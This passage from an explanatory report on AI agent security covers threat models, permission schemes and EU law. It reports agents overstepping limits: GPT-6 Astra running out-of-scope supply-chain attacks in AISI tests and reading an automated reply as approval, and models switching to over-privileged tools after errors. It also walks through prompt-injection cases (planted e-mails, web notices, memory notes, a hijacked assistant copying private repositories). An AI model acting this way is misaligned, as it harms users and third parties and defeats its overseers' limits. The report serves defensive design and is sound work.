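| More tools | If each tool is safe, the set is safe | Paths from one tool's results to another tool's actions |
| Open-ended tools, such as a shell, a browser or code execution | A tool's name shows what a call will do | Everything the machine or browser can reach, as assets |
| Tools found at run time | The developer has vetted every tool | The makers of unknown tools, as attackers |
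| Lasting memory | An attack ends with the session | The memory itself, as an asset and as a path |
| Longer runs | Text keeps the rank of its source | The software that rebuilds the context window, as a path |
| Delegation to other agents | An agent can do only what its own tools allow | Other agents, as attackers and as holders of authority |
| A more capable model with the same tools | Limits that held the old model will hold the new one | The agent, as an attacker of its own limits |

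New tools can make existing ones less trustworthy. Chu cites research in which one malicious tool corrupted the results of others because they all shared a context window. The danger is greater when an agent finds tools for itself. Parkinson and colleagues cite a count of tens of thousands of MCP servers, and Chu cites a study that found 47 malicious ones in public registries. Those 47 may be a tiny share, but a developer who vetted an agent's original tools can't know which servers it will connect to later.

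Memory lets planted text take effect weeks later, as in the refund case described earlier. Chu found no benchmark that tested attacks that persist across sessions. Stored text can also gain influence without anyone planting it. For example, an agent might note that the printer's last ten invoices were correct, and later treat the note as a reason not to check the next one. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that a stored description should need explicit permission to direct a plan or a tool call. The survey also covers research in which individually acceptable experiences combined to make an agent unsafe, so reviewing memories one at a time may not be enough.

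During a long run, the software around the model rebuilds the context window many times, and it may change the apparent source of a passage. For example, it might copy a planted line from the printer's e-mail into a to-do list, then supply the list as part of the manager's request. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) uses the term "instruction privilege escalation" for cases where text from a tool returns with the rank of the user or the system prompt. Training a model to rank the manager above an e-mail doesn't help, because the planted line now appears under the manager's name.

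Delegation extends an agent's authority to whatever it can get other agents to do. An agent that only reads e-mail can still cause a payment if a second agent pays whatever the first one requests. A designer who assessed the two separately would miss this risk, concluding that the first can't spend money and the second never reads text from strangers.

### When every call is authorised

In the GitHub attack described earlier, the agent read public issues, read private repositories and opened a pull request, all of which the user's account allowed. This fits what Chu calls semantic privilege escalation, in which each of an agent's calls is authorised but their combined effect goes beyond what the authorisation was meant to cover. In ordinary privilege escalation, an attacker typically exploits a software flaw to gain a permission. Here nobody gains a permission and no software malfunctions,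 so an access control system that checks one call at a time does not detect the attack.

As with other injections, the planted text doesn't have to defeat the model's safety training. The attack misuses permissions the agent already has, which *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) calls "capability abuse".

Standing permissions make such sequences easier. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a user who, tired of prompts, chooses "Always Allow" for a file search tool, intending it for one sales project. The tool can also search the user's home directory, so the agent searches there without asking and sends the sensitive files it finds through an e-mail tool the user has also authorised. A standing permission for a file tool may also cover deleting files, not just listing them.

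*Conflux* (2026) defines privilege escalation differently, as a property of a single action. An action escalates privilege if anyone who influenced it lacked the authority to take it, and a sequence of actions escalates privilege only if at least one of them does. By this definition, the pull request in the GitHub case was an escalation, because the stranger who wrote the issue had no right to publish the owner's private material. A check on that one call could have stopped the attack, but only with a complete record of whose text had influenced the call.

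Even a complete record would not reveal every harmful combination. Suppose the manager lets the agent answer suppliers' routine questions. In separate replies to the printer, it mentions that there will be no orders after May, the office will be empty from June, and an outside accountant will handle invoices after that. Each answer is harmless on its own, and no unauthorized person influenced it, but together they reveal that the firm is closing. Preventing this would require checking each reply together with the earlier ones.

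### What the number of sequences shows

An agent's permissions can far exceed what its task requires. In an example from Parkinson and colleagues, a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with a broad access token can use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository its user can access. Summarising the open issues in one repository requires just two read-only tools. Excess permissions were common before agents, too. One vendor's study found that the accounts it examined used 1% of their permissions.

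An agent with 40 tools can make 40³ = 64,000 different three-step sequences if tools can repeat and order matters, compared with 2³ = 8 for an agent with two tools. Real tasks often take more steps. At ten steps, the 40-tool agent has about ten quadrillion possible sequences and the two-tool agent has 1,024. A designer therefore can't establish that a 40-tool agent is safe by reviewing every sequence.

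The number of sequences is a poor measure of risk, though. Most of the 64,000 are harmless or pointless, and an attacker needs only one that works. Adding a harmless 41st tool would raise the total to 68,921. The total also depends on what is counted as a choice. If every tool could act on any of 50 repositories, counting each tool-repository pair separately would give 2,000 choices at each step and eight billion three-step sequences, but the token would be no more dangerous.

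It is more useful to ask what kinds of sequence a permission allows. If 24 of the 40 tools only read, then 24³ = 13,824 three-call sequences change nothing, and the other 50,176 (78%) contain at least one write. The two tools that the task needs only read, so no sequence of them contains a write. This count still treats all writes alike, although one may add a label to an issue and another may publish a customer's address.

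### Agents that choose too much power

Excess permissions would matter less if agents reliably chose the least powerful tool that could do the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do in 544 scenarios from eight fields, including business, coding and health care. In each scenario, the agent had a task and six simulated tools, any of which could complete it. Three tools had ordinary permissions, and the other three exceeded what the task needed, for instance by using an administrator's access or bypassing a safeguard.

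The ordinary tools produced temporary errors, such as a lost connection, that had nothing to do with permissions. A choice counted as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool within five turns, before trying all three ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, but below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

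GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but when tools returned errors, it switched to one after trying a single ordinary tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. An agent that normally respects least privilege may stop doing so when a server is down. An attacker who can make a tool fail may also be able to push the agent towards a more powerful one without planting any text.

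The 30% figure depends on the test's design, since ordinary tools probably fail less often in daily work. But Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* that the measure also misses some unnecessary uses of power. In one scenario, the agent has to record that an employee has a new manager. It can use the normal personnel system, or write directly to the company's database and skip the usual checks. If it tries each ordinary tool once and then writes to the database, the benchmark doesn't count this as over-privileged, even though any of the ordinary tools would have worked on a second try.

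The same researchers tested whether agents choose over-privileged tools because they don't realise how powerful those tools are. When each tool's description included its level of privilege, over-privileged choices fell by up to 19.3 percentage points. On most models, however, this mainly delayed the use of a powerful tool until the agent had tried all the ordinary ones.

### Why clicks and commands resist policy

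A monitor can limit a payment tool because the tool's arguments (an amount, an account and a reference) have fixed meanings. Clicks are harder to limit because the same click may close a notice or confirm an order, depending on the page. The firm's rules cover payments and messages, but the monitor receives clicks and keystrokes. Christodorescu and colleagues connect this mismatch to the "semantic gap", a long-standing problem in computer security. They describe a system called ceLLMate that instead checks the requests a browser sends to websites, where it is easier to tell an order from a closed notice.

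A shell command's effect depends on more than its text. It also depends on the folder where the command runs, the machine's settings and the contents of any script it starts. For example, the command to run a project's tests looks the same even if the agent has just rewritten the tests. A list of forbidden commands offers little protection, because the agent can often get the same result with a different command or a short program of its own.

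Rice's theorem, published in 1953, implies that no checker can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program will ever delete a file. A checker can still be safe if it blocks every command it can't analyse, but then it will block a lot of legitimate work.

The right policy also changes with the task. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it, but an agent's task can change with each user request. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. The agent should be able only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write. Software could derive the new policy from the conversation, but the context window now contains the text of the issue,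 which an outsider may have written to influence the policy. Clearing the window would remove that danger, but it would also erase anything useful the agent had learned.

### The agent as an attacker of its own limits

A more capable model can do more harm with the same tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network without deliberately adding a way in, then asked models to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

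A designer who had tested only Sol might reasonably have treated that network as a barrier. AISI lists many reasons not to generalise from the network to real companies, including that no security staff were watching it, some Windows protections were off, and a router misconfiguration gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. AISI had also told the models to attack, so the test measured what they could do, not whether they would stay within their instructions.

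AISI published a test of the second question on 28 September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the agents were given a security test to carry out inside a simulation. AISI checked whether they attacked targets outside the test's scope using supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. No outsider had planted instructions to attack those targets. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are meant to block this activity, were off.

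These percentages count only successful attacks, so they depend on both willingness and ability. GPT-5.5's zero therefore doesn't show that it always stayed in scope. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

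Such behaviour changes what the enforcement layer must withstand. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the model a potential attacker of the trusted computing base and argues that every interface the agent can reach must resist deliberate attacks. The software-installation service in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident was one of these interfaces.

A designer can adopt this standard without believing the model is malicious. The paper aims to prevent forbidden actions whether they result from planted text, a mistake or a goal the model acquired in training, so it makes no assumption about the model's motives.

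### Do the tests overstate the risk?

AISI's simulation probably overstates how often Astra would attack outsiders in ordinary use. OpenAI's standard safeguards would be on, most users would not ask for a security test, and a person might refuse the agent's request for permission. AISI's main concern is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

However, OpenAI also reports that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and that it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. In realistic browsing and office tests, OpenAI found Astra much less likely than Sol to take harmful actions such as unauthorised transactions.

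The two sets of results are compatible. A model may behave better than its predecessor in most office and coding work but worse in a security test, where the job includes breaking into systems and greater skill lets the model complete more attacks. A firm should therefore give most weight to tests that resemble its own tasks.

Unsanctioned attacks have also happened outside simulations. In an earlier exercise, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks. The agents had live internet access, and some acted against real systems outside the test. OpenAI attributes two unsanctioned actions to GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison calls the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had provided internet access and switched off the classifiers. AISI also hadn't told the agents how they could use the internet, which it considers a possible cause.

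Those conditions make the tests poor forecasts of how often an ordinary agent will misbehave, so the results don't imply that an office assistant would attack someone in 29.2% of its runs. The conditions matter less when the tests are used in a threat model, because a designer needs to know what an agent might do when a safeguard fails, and people often give agents unclear instructions. When AISI rewrote the simulation's instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on other targets, so it would be a mistake to rely on a written instruction as the only limit.

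### One assistant, before and after

The invoice agent's original threat model assumed that attacks would arrive by e-mail. A monitor on the agent's payment tool enforced the £2,000 limit and the supplier list.

Suppose the firm now gives the agent a browser to download invoices from suppliers' websites, and a memory to keep notes on each supplier. The browser uses the manager's profile, which is logged in to several websites, including the bank's.

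| | Before | With a browser and memory |
|---|---|---|
| What needs protection | The firm's money and correspondence | Also every account open in the browser, and the agent's notes |
| Who may attack | Anyone who can e-mail the firm | Also anyone who can put text on a page the agent visits |
| How planted text arrives | In an e-mail that the agent reads for its current task | Also on a web page, or in a note from an earlier session |
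| How long it can affect the agent | One session | Until someone finds and deletes the note |
| What an attacker can make the agent pay | Up to £2,000 at a time, to listed suppliers | Whatever the bank's website allows |
| What the monitor checks | Every payment | Only payments made through the payment tool |
| How the designer should regard the agent | Easily fooled, with few ways round its limits | Easily fooled, with a way round its payment limit |

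An attack could now start on a supplier's website, where someone has added a false notice about how to pay. The agent reads the page while downloading an invoice and saves the notice in its memory. Three weeks later, a genuine invoice for £3,500 arrives by e-mail. The agent checks its memory, opens the bank's website and sends the money to the account in the notice. The e-mail contains nothing suspicious, and that session's log doesn't include the page where the attack began.

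The agent might also bypass the limit without an attacker. If the payment tool returned an error, the agent could use the bank's website instead, much as GPT-5.2 turned to more powerful tools after ordinary ones had failed. Because the printer had received its money on time, the manager might not realise that the £2,000 limit had stopped working.

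## How can an agent gain authority without losing its limits?

The invoice agent lost its payment limit because the firm connected the manager's whole browser profile, when the agent only needed to download invoices from a few websites. A fixed, broad grant like this spares the manager from approving anything, but anyone who hijacks the agent also gets all the authority its task doesn't use. A narrow grant gives an attacker less authority, but when a supplier moves its invoices to a new site, the agent must stop or ask for access, and a manager who receives many such requests may start approving them without looking.

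In practice, people usually grant broad permissions. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more permissions than they needed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that an agent's permissions change with its current task, and that any increase require explicit authorisation. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this.

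### Narrowing freely, widening with approval

Shi, He and colleagues (2025) designed the policy system *Progent* mainly to stop attacks that need a new tool or recipient, and it did little to stop altered refunds in the tests described earlier. In their example, a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's e-mail titled "TODOs for the week" says. At first the policy allows only a search for that e-mail. The e-mail asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the chat service Slack, so the policy expands to let the agent read mail and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy can shrink again to allow posts to that name only.

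A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Each rule names a tool and limits its arguments, and software blocks any call that no rule allows. Since planted text may influence the proposals, an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold together, compares each one with the current policy. If *A* is the set of calls that the current policy allows and *A′* is the set that the proposed policy would allow, the change is a narrowing when

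*A′* ⊆ *A*

A policy change is a narrowing if the new policy allows nothing that the old one blocked. Progent applies narrowings automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval, even if it removes ten permissions and adds only one. Suppose one of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the model that proposes policies responds by proposing permission to send e-mail, the solver will classify the change as an expansion.

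On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so these results come from the policies, not the approval step. The first policy, without later changes, cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. Human review cut it to 0%, but the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would reject any expansion that added a malicious address, which a busy manager might not do.

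Only 6% of the policy changes on AgentDojo were expansions, which suggests that users would face few requests. The figure might have been higher if the researchers had not allowed all non-sensitive, read-only tools from the start. Three adaptive attacks, including text that told the policy model to permit the attacker's tool, raised the attack success rate only slightly.

Progent probably did so much better here than in the refund tests because most AgentDojo attacks need a tool or recipient that the user's task doesn't, so a policy can exclude them. The refund attacks changed only the amount. Progent guarantees that an agent's authority won't grow without approval, but that guarantee doesn't limit what an attacker can do with authority the agent already has.

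### Hiding a tool until the task needs it

Progent blocks a call after the model has proposed it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) instead keeps a risky tool off the model's tool list until the task needs the tool and a trusted source has authorised its use.

To judge need, software looks for the cheapest sequence of tools that reaches the user's goal. With the paper's default settings,

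cost of a sequence = number of steps + 2 × total risk

A tool that only reads has a risk of 0, one that makes a reversible change has a risk of 1, and one whose action is irreversible or visible to outsiders, such as sending money, has a risk of 4. Each step with a risk of 4 adds a penalty of 8 to its route, so the software prefers a safe route that takes up to seven more steps. If the task needs a high-risk tool, the software hides it until a particular fact is on record, which is a confirmed recipient for an e-mail and a confirmed payment for a transfer. When no trusted tool can supply the fact, the agent stops and asks for help.

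Iyer and Babu tested this on 80 simulated tasks in which a risky tool looked useful before anyone had authorised it. They planted an instruction to use such a tool, in three wordings per task. With a comparison filter that checks only whether the task needs a tool, each of seven models made the planted call in 25% of the 240 trials. None did so with the authorisation rule, and the models still completed every task that required a risky tool.

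The rate is 25% for every model because of the benchmark, which Iyer and Babu wrote themselves. In 20 of its 80 tasks, the comparison filter showed the risky tool too early. The zero is also unsurprising, because a model can't call a tool that the software has withheld. The more informative result is that the rate went back up to 25% when planted text could forge the authorising fact.

The protection therefore depends on who can create that fact. In the benchmark, opening an e-mail can confirm the recipient of a reply from the message's verified details. This may be enough for a reply, but knowing who sent an e-mail doesn't show who owns the bank account it mentions. The method also doesn't check the amount of an authorised payment, and it can miss harm from a sequence of individually low-risk tools.

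### Taking away what the task didn't need

An agent's permissions tend to accumulate, because removing one might break something. *AgentBetta* (Babu, 2026) addresses this by testing removals. It starts with a small configuration. If a task fails, it tries to work out which of eight things was lacking, such as tools, permissions or context, and adds only that. After a success, it can remove one thing and run the task again. The removal stands only if the result still passes an independent check.

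On 58 simulated tasks, AgentBetta completed 53 and an agent with everything switched on completed 54. The median number of tools available was zero for AgentBetta and five for the other agent. In a larger set of runs, 56% of 2,393 trial reductions left the task working, but 1,566 of those trials only swapped in a cheaper model. Half of the 156 trials that removed a tool succeeded. This suggests that agents often have tools they don't need, but it isn't direct evidence about permissions, because no trial removed one.

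Babu didn't test resistance to planted instructions. In a small pilot on real coding problems, AgentBetta succeeded in one of 16 runs, while a specialised coding agent succeeded in 12, so AgentBetta's economy can greatly reduce the number of problems it solves. The method also requires tasks that are safe to repeat. A firm could use the method on a copy of its accounts, but it can't pay the printer twice to find out whether a permission was necessary.

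AgentBetta treats adding permissions differently from removing them. It can request a new permission, but someone outside the agent has to grant it.

### Permissions that expire

Many organisations already give administrators powerful access for a few hours at a time. GitHub can similarly issue a token that lasts one hour and covers only named repositories. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which the agent receives authority for a particular call after software checks the call's arguments and where they came from. The agent needs a credential to make its first request, and a powerful one would defeat the purpose of these limits. The paper therefore proposes a first credential that proves only which program is making the request.

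An alternative is to set all of an agent's permissions at the start. The system in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) predicts them from the task description, so an agent that is hijacked later can't influence the choice. But for some tasks, like the one in Alice's e-mail, the necessary permissions become clear only as the work proceeds.

Expiry limits how long a permission lasts, but an approval can go wrong before it expires. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 17 security flaws that the makers of three agent products had fixed. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the agent did. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after circumstances changed, for example after someone rewrote an approved script.

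Software can authorise an action that nobody approved if it checks two true facts separately. Suppose the manager approves an invoice for £1,400, and the printer then sends a corrected version for £1,900. She approves that too, then withdraws the second approval. Her approval of the £1,400 version is still live. If the software checks separately whether a live approval exists and whether the invoice is the current version, both checks pass, and the agent pays £1,900 without permission.

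Santos-Grueiro proposes single-use permissions tied to one exact action. The service that carries out the action checks the permission as it makes the change. In one test, coding agents prepared a software release, and the owner then silently withdrew permission to publish it. A service that checked only whether the files had changed published all 12 releases. The protected service published none, but its refusal didn't have to end the task. In 11 of the 12 cases, the agent went on to publish to a test site for which it had separate permission.

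### Elastic least privilege

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed elastic least privilege, which combines several of these ideas and adds a price for holding authority. They have not tested the scheme or built a prototype, and the numbers in their worked example are illustrative.

In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government, suggested giving intelligence staff a supply of risk tokens to spend on access to secret documents. In later versions for company employees, each spending decision took effort, and people might use up their remaining budget before it expired. An agent can compare token charges at every step without getting tired, but the threat of an audit doesn't deter it, so something outside the model has to enforce the budget.

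In the proposal, a program called the issuer does this by granting and withdrawing the agent's credentials. The table shows the main parts, with settings from the worked example, in which a coding assistant can access 50 GitHub repositories, 48 of them private.

| Part | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Sets what the agent always holds, at no cost | Reading issues in two public repositories |
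| Envelope | Sets the most it may hold unless the owner changes the policy | Reading and writing code in all 50 repositories; opening pull requests |
| Ceiling | Rules out some permissions and combinations at any price | Deletion, administrative changes, and the three Rule of Two properties together |
| Lease | Limits how long it keeps an extra permission | 60 minutes for reading, 20 for writing |
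| Budget | Limits its spending on extra permissions | 600 units, refilling at 5 a minute |

The agent's owner sets the baseline and envelope, and the organisation's security team sets the ceiling. The planner, the part of the agent that chooses its next step, receives the cost of each permission it could add and of those it holds but isn't using. It can return a permission early to save money.

The price rises as a session gets closer to a forbidden combination. If *P* is the set of properties in the combination and *H* is the set that the session has acquired,

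proximity = |*P* ∩ *H*| / |*P*|

multiplier *s* = 1 / (1 − proximity)

The Rule of Two combination has three properties. A session with one of them has a proximity of 1/3 and a multiplier of 1.5. With two, the multiplier is 3. A third property would mean dividing by zero, but the issuer checks the ceiling first and refuses the request without calculating a price. If there are several forbidden combinations, the issuer uses the one the session is closest to.

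The cost per minute of all the extra permissions the agent holds is

*s* × (*k*₁*w*₁ + *k*₂*w*₂ + …)

Here *w* is a permission's power: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor *k* makes repeated requests more expensive. When the agent makes a request, the issuer sets its *k* to

*k* = 1 + 0.25 × Σ 2^(−*t*/30)

where the sum covers all the agent's earlier requests, including refused ones, and *t* is the number of minutes since each. A request made just now adds 0.25, and one made half an hour ago adds 0.125.

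The multiplier applies to every extra permission the agent holds, so adding one that brings the session closer to the ceiling also raises the charge for the others. An agent therefore can't reduce the total charge by acquiring a dangerous combination one permission at a time.

### The worked example

At minute 40, the user asks the assistant to repair a public project. The session already has one property, untrusted input, because anyone can write a public issue. Reading the code would therefore use 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write would add an external channel and raise the multiplier to 3, so reading and writing together would use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute.

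An assistant that tries to use fewer units reads the code first. At minute 46 it requests permission to write, with *k* at about 1.22 because of its earlier request. The total is now 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3), or about 14 units a minute. It finishes at minute 52 and returns both permissions, having used 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. Taking both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

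At minute 90, in a new session, the assistant summarises another project's issues. One issue contains an instruction to collect and publish the user's private code, which the assistant follows.

| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 92 | The assistant gets access to a first private repository, at 3.5 units a minute, then requests another every minute |
| 96 | It tries to open a public pull request, and the ceiling blocks it |
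| 99 | It gets access to an eighth repository, and the total cost reaches 49.3 units a minute |
| 100 | It can't afford a ninth, so the issuer asks the owner |
| 110 | The budget runs out, and the issuer withdraws access to all eight |
| 125 | The assistant tries another pull request, and the ceiling blocks it again |
| 130 | The request to the owner expires unanswered |

The issuer grants a permission only if the remaining budget could cover the new total rate for ten minutes. A ninth repository would have raised the rate to about 59 units a minute, or about 590 over ten minutes, and only about 450 were left. The issuer also adds later requests to the one already waiting, so the owner sees a single request for 22 private repositories while the agent is summarizing public issues, which should look more suspicious than 22 separate prompts.

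The ceiling stopped the theft. The budget only limited how many private repositories the assistant could open and for how long.

By minute 125, the assistant no longer had access to any private repository, but the code it had read was still in its context window. A session therefore keeps every property it has acquired until the system discards its context, even if the agent has returned the permission. Sub-agents inherit these properties and share the same budget, because otherwise the assistant could hand the private code to a new agent with a clean record. The assistant can't reset its own record, because the issuer starts a new session only when the owner begins a task.

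This rule is simpler than labelling every piece of data, but it blocks harmless work. After reading a public issue and a private file, the assistant can't publish anything, even text unrelated to the file. Deliberately moving private code to a public repository would need a one-off exception from the owner, or a trusted step that passes cleaned material to a separate session.

### What could go wrong

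Parkinson and colleagues derive a limit that holds however the model behaves. Over any period, the power of the extra permissions multiplied by the time the agent holds them can't exceed the starting budget plus the refill and any top-ups from the owner. For an hour that starts with a full budget, the limit is 900 units, enough at the lowest rate to write to five repositories for the whole hour. Delays in withdrawing credentials can push the total slightly higher.

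The limit holds only if every route to a resource goes through the issuer. The manager's browser profile would break the limit, because it stores a bank login that the issuer never granted. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compulsory layer between agents and the operating system to close such gaps, and argues that operators could then safely give agents more powerful tools. Someone would still have to decide which uses of those tools to allow.

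Someone also has to choose the weights. Parkinson and colleagues accept that the absolute values are arbitrary, but argue that their order need not be, since platforms already rank reading below writing and writing below administration. Their limit holds for any positive weights, but poor weights could make the agent stop constantly or let it hold too much authority. The classes are also coarse, since payments of £10 and £10,000 both count as writes. A permission budget therefore can't replace a limit on payment amounts.

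Many small grants can still add up to harm, because the agent's budget limits how long it holds permissions, not what it does with them. Suppose the hijacked assistant needs two seconds to copy each repository and then returns the permission immediately. With the example's settings, it could copy all 48 private repositories in under two minutes, using about 34 of its 600 units. The ceiling would still stop it from publishing them. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a disclosure can take seconds, and recommend that anything irreversible be forbidden or require approval each time. Most payments are irreversible, so this recommendation would cover them.

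Small grants can also add up over months. When an agent keeps requesting the same permission, the system proposes that the owner add it to the baseline. Each addition may be reasonable, but together they can recreate the broad grant the owner wanted to avoid.

The scheme does not track data after it passes to another principal. The firm's agent could send its accounts to an outside accountant from a session that has read no untrusted text. The accountant's agent might later read a malicious web page and publish the accounts, even though no session at the firm would have had all three properties. Labels attached to the file could help, but only if the accountant's system enforces them. A similar problem can arise inside the firm if an agent keeps memory between sessions, which the proposal assumes it does not. A saved note could carry planted text or a confidential figure into a new session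 that the scheme treats as having read neither.

It is also unclear whether agents would respond to prices. In the tests of tool descriptions discussed earlier, telling agents how powerful each tool was mostly delayed their use of the powerful ones. Enforcing the budget may therefore matter more than showing it. Parkinson and colleagues suggest comparing agents that see no prices, agents told to prefer low privileges, agents that see prices, and agents that see prices and have an enforced budget. Such a study should also test two attacks that the scheme makes possible: a hijacked agent could waste the budget to block legitimate work, or use the prices to find out which files are sensitive.

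### Adding one tool

A firm can add tools carefully without waiting for such a system. Suppose a manager at the firm has an assistant that reads and answers her e-mail, and she now wants it to pay invoices as well. The firm could review the change in six steps.

1. **List what the tool can read, change and send out.** The bank connection shows balances, past payments and suppliers' account numbers. It makes payments, and may also add payees or set up standing orders. Besides money, it can send out information, because the recipient sees the text in the payment reference. If the bank offers a version that can't add payees, the firm should use that one.

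2. **Check for forbidden combinations.** The assistant had all three Rule of Two properties even before the change, since it reads strangers' e-mails, sees private correspondence and sends replies. The session that reads e-mail should therefore not have the payment tool. It can pass an invoice number and an amount, in fixed fields, to separate payment software, which looks up the account in the supplier list. Starting a second session won't help if that session reads the same e-mails.

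3. **Look for harmful sequences with the existing tools.** It is easier to start from a harm and work backwards than to list every sequence. To pay a thief, someone has to change the account number, or redirect the login to the bank. If the bank sends password-reset links to the manager's mailbox, the assistant may already have a way into the account. It can also send e-mail from her address, so the payment software shouldn't accept an e-mail from her as approval.

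4. **Set the scope and expiry.** Each permission should cover one invoice, one listed account and one amount that matches the firm's order, up to £2,000. It should work once and expire after, say, ten minutes, and the payment software should check it at the moment of payment. A daily limit of £5,000 would cap the damage from many small payments. Any change to the supplier list should wait until a person has called the supplier on a number the firm already has.

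5. **Attack it adaptively.** Using a test account, testers who know all these rules should revise their attacks after each failure. They should try false amounts, text planted in one session to take effect in another, and a payment tool that returns errors. The firm should record how many tries each success took and how many genuine invoices the assistant still handled. It should expect some attacks to fool the model, but an attack that gets past the payment limit reveals a fault to fix before anyone uses the tool.

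6. **Decide what triggers a new review.** A new tool, lasting memory, a different model, a higher limit or a change to the bank's interface should each trigger one, as should any payment that bypasses the payment software. The firm should also set a regular date for removing permissions that nobody has used, after checking on the test account that routine work still succeeds. Several months without an incident are not enough reason to raise the limit.

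The manager would still handle new suppliers, disputed amounts and invoices above £2,000 herself. If a planted e-mail completely hijacked the session that reads her mail, the attacker could use the payment software only to get a genuine order paid too early, as long as the supplier list and order records were correct and out of the assistant's reach. The attacker could also stop the assistant from passing on an invoice, and the manager might not find out until the supplier complained.

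## What does the law require?

No law requires a review like the six steps above. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, comes closest. Its security rule for "high-risk" AI systems fits prompt injection fairly well, but the rule doesn't apply until December 2027 and won't cover most invoice agents. Data protection, cybersecurity and competition law already apply to some of the harm agents do. To keep the examples under EU law, suppose the firm with the invoice agent is in Dublin and pays in euros.

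### Article 15(5) and prompt injection

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Paragraph 5, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, lists attacks that technical measures must address where appropriate. These attacks include poisoned training data and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", such as adversarial examples and model evasion.

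A thief's e-mail becomes an input once it enters the context window, as the paragraph doesn't require inputs to come from the user, and the thief designed it. It is harder to decide whether a model that obeys the e-mail makes a "mistake". It seems to, because paying a thief is plainly a mistake when judged by the job the agent is supposed to do. A provider could argue for a narrower reading, because adversarial examples come from research on classifiers, where someone might alter a photograph slightly so that a program mislabels it. A model that obeys a planted instruction may have understood the text perfectly, and its developer trained it to follow instructions.

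The paragraph's first sentence is also wider, requiring resilience against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. Anyone may e-mail the firm, but that doesn't authorise them to redirect its payments. The list of attacks only states what the measures must include, so it doesn't narrow this duty. Indirect prompt injection almost certainly falls under Article 15(5), though courts can't confirm this until the rule applies.

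Collusion fits much less well, because it can happen without an outsider. Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with other systems. Two agents that have learned to keep prices high have made no error in this sense. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) divides the causes of unintended outputs into adversarial ones and non-adversarial ones, such as data that differ from the training data. Agents that coordinate well against their principals belong in neither group.

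Article 15(5) sets no maximum attack success rate. It requires measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and the law firm Lewis Silkin notes that the Act does little to explain the attacks it lists. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) read it more strictly, arguing that a provider must enforce an agent's permissions outside the model, not through the system prompt. They cite Article 15(4), but the cybersecurity duty they mean is in paragraph 5. The failures of model-based defences support their view. Still, the text doesn't require any particular technique, so a provider could argue that a different one is enough if it had good evidence.

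### Which agents are high-risk?

An AI system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, with some exceptions, or if it is a regulated product that needs an independent assessment or a safety component of one. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the rules for both groups because standards and national authorities weren't ready.

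| Agent | High-risk? | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Pays a firm's invoices | Usually not | – |
| Writes and tests code | Usually not | – |
| Ranks job applicants | Yes, as an employment use | 2 December 2027 |
| Assesses people's creditworthiness | Yes, as access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| Suggests diagnoses, as a regulated medical device | Yes, if the device needs independent assessment | 2 August 2028 |

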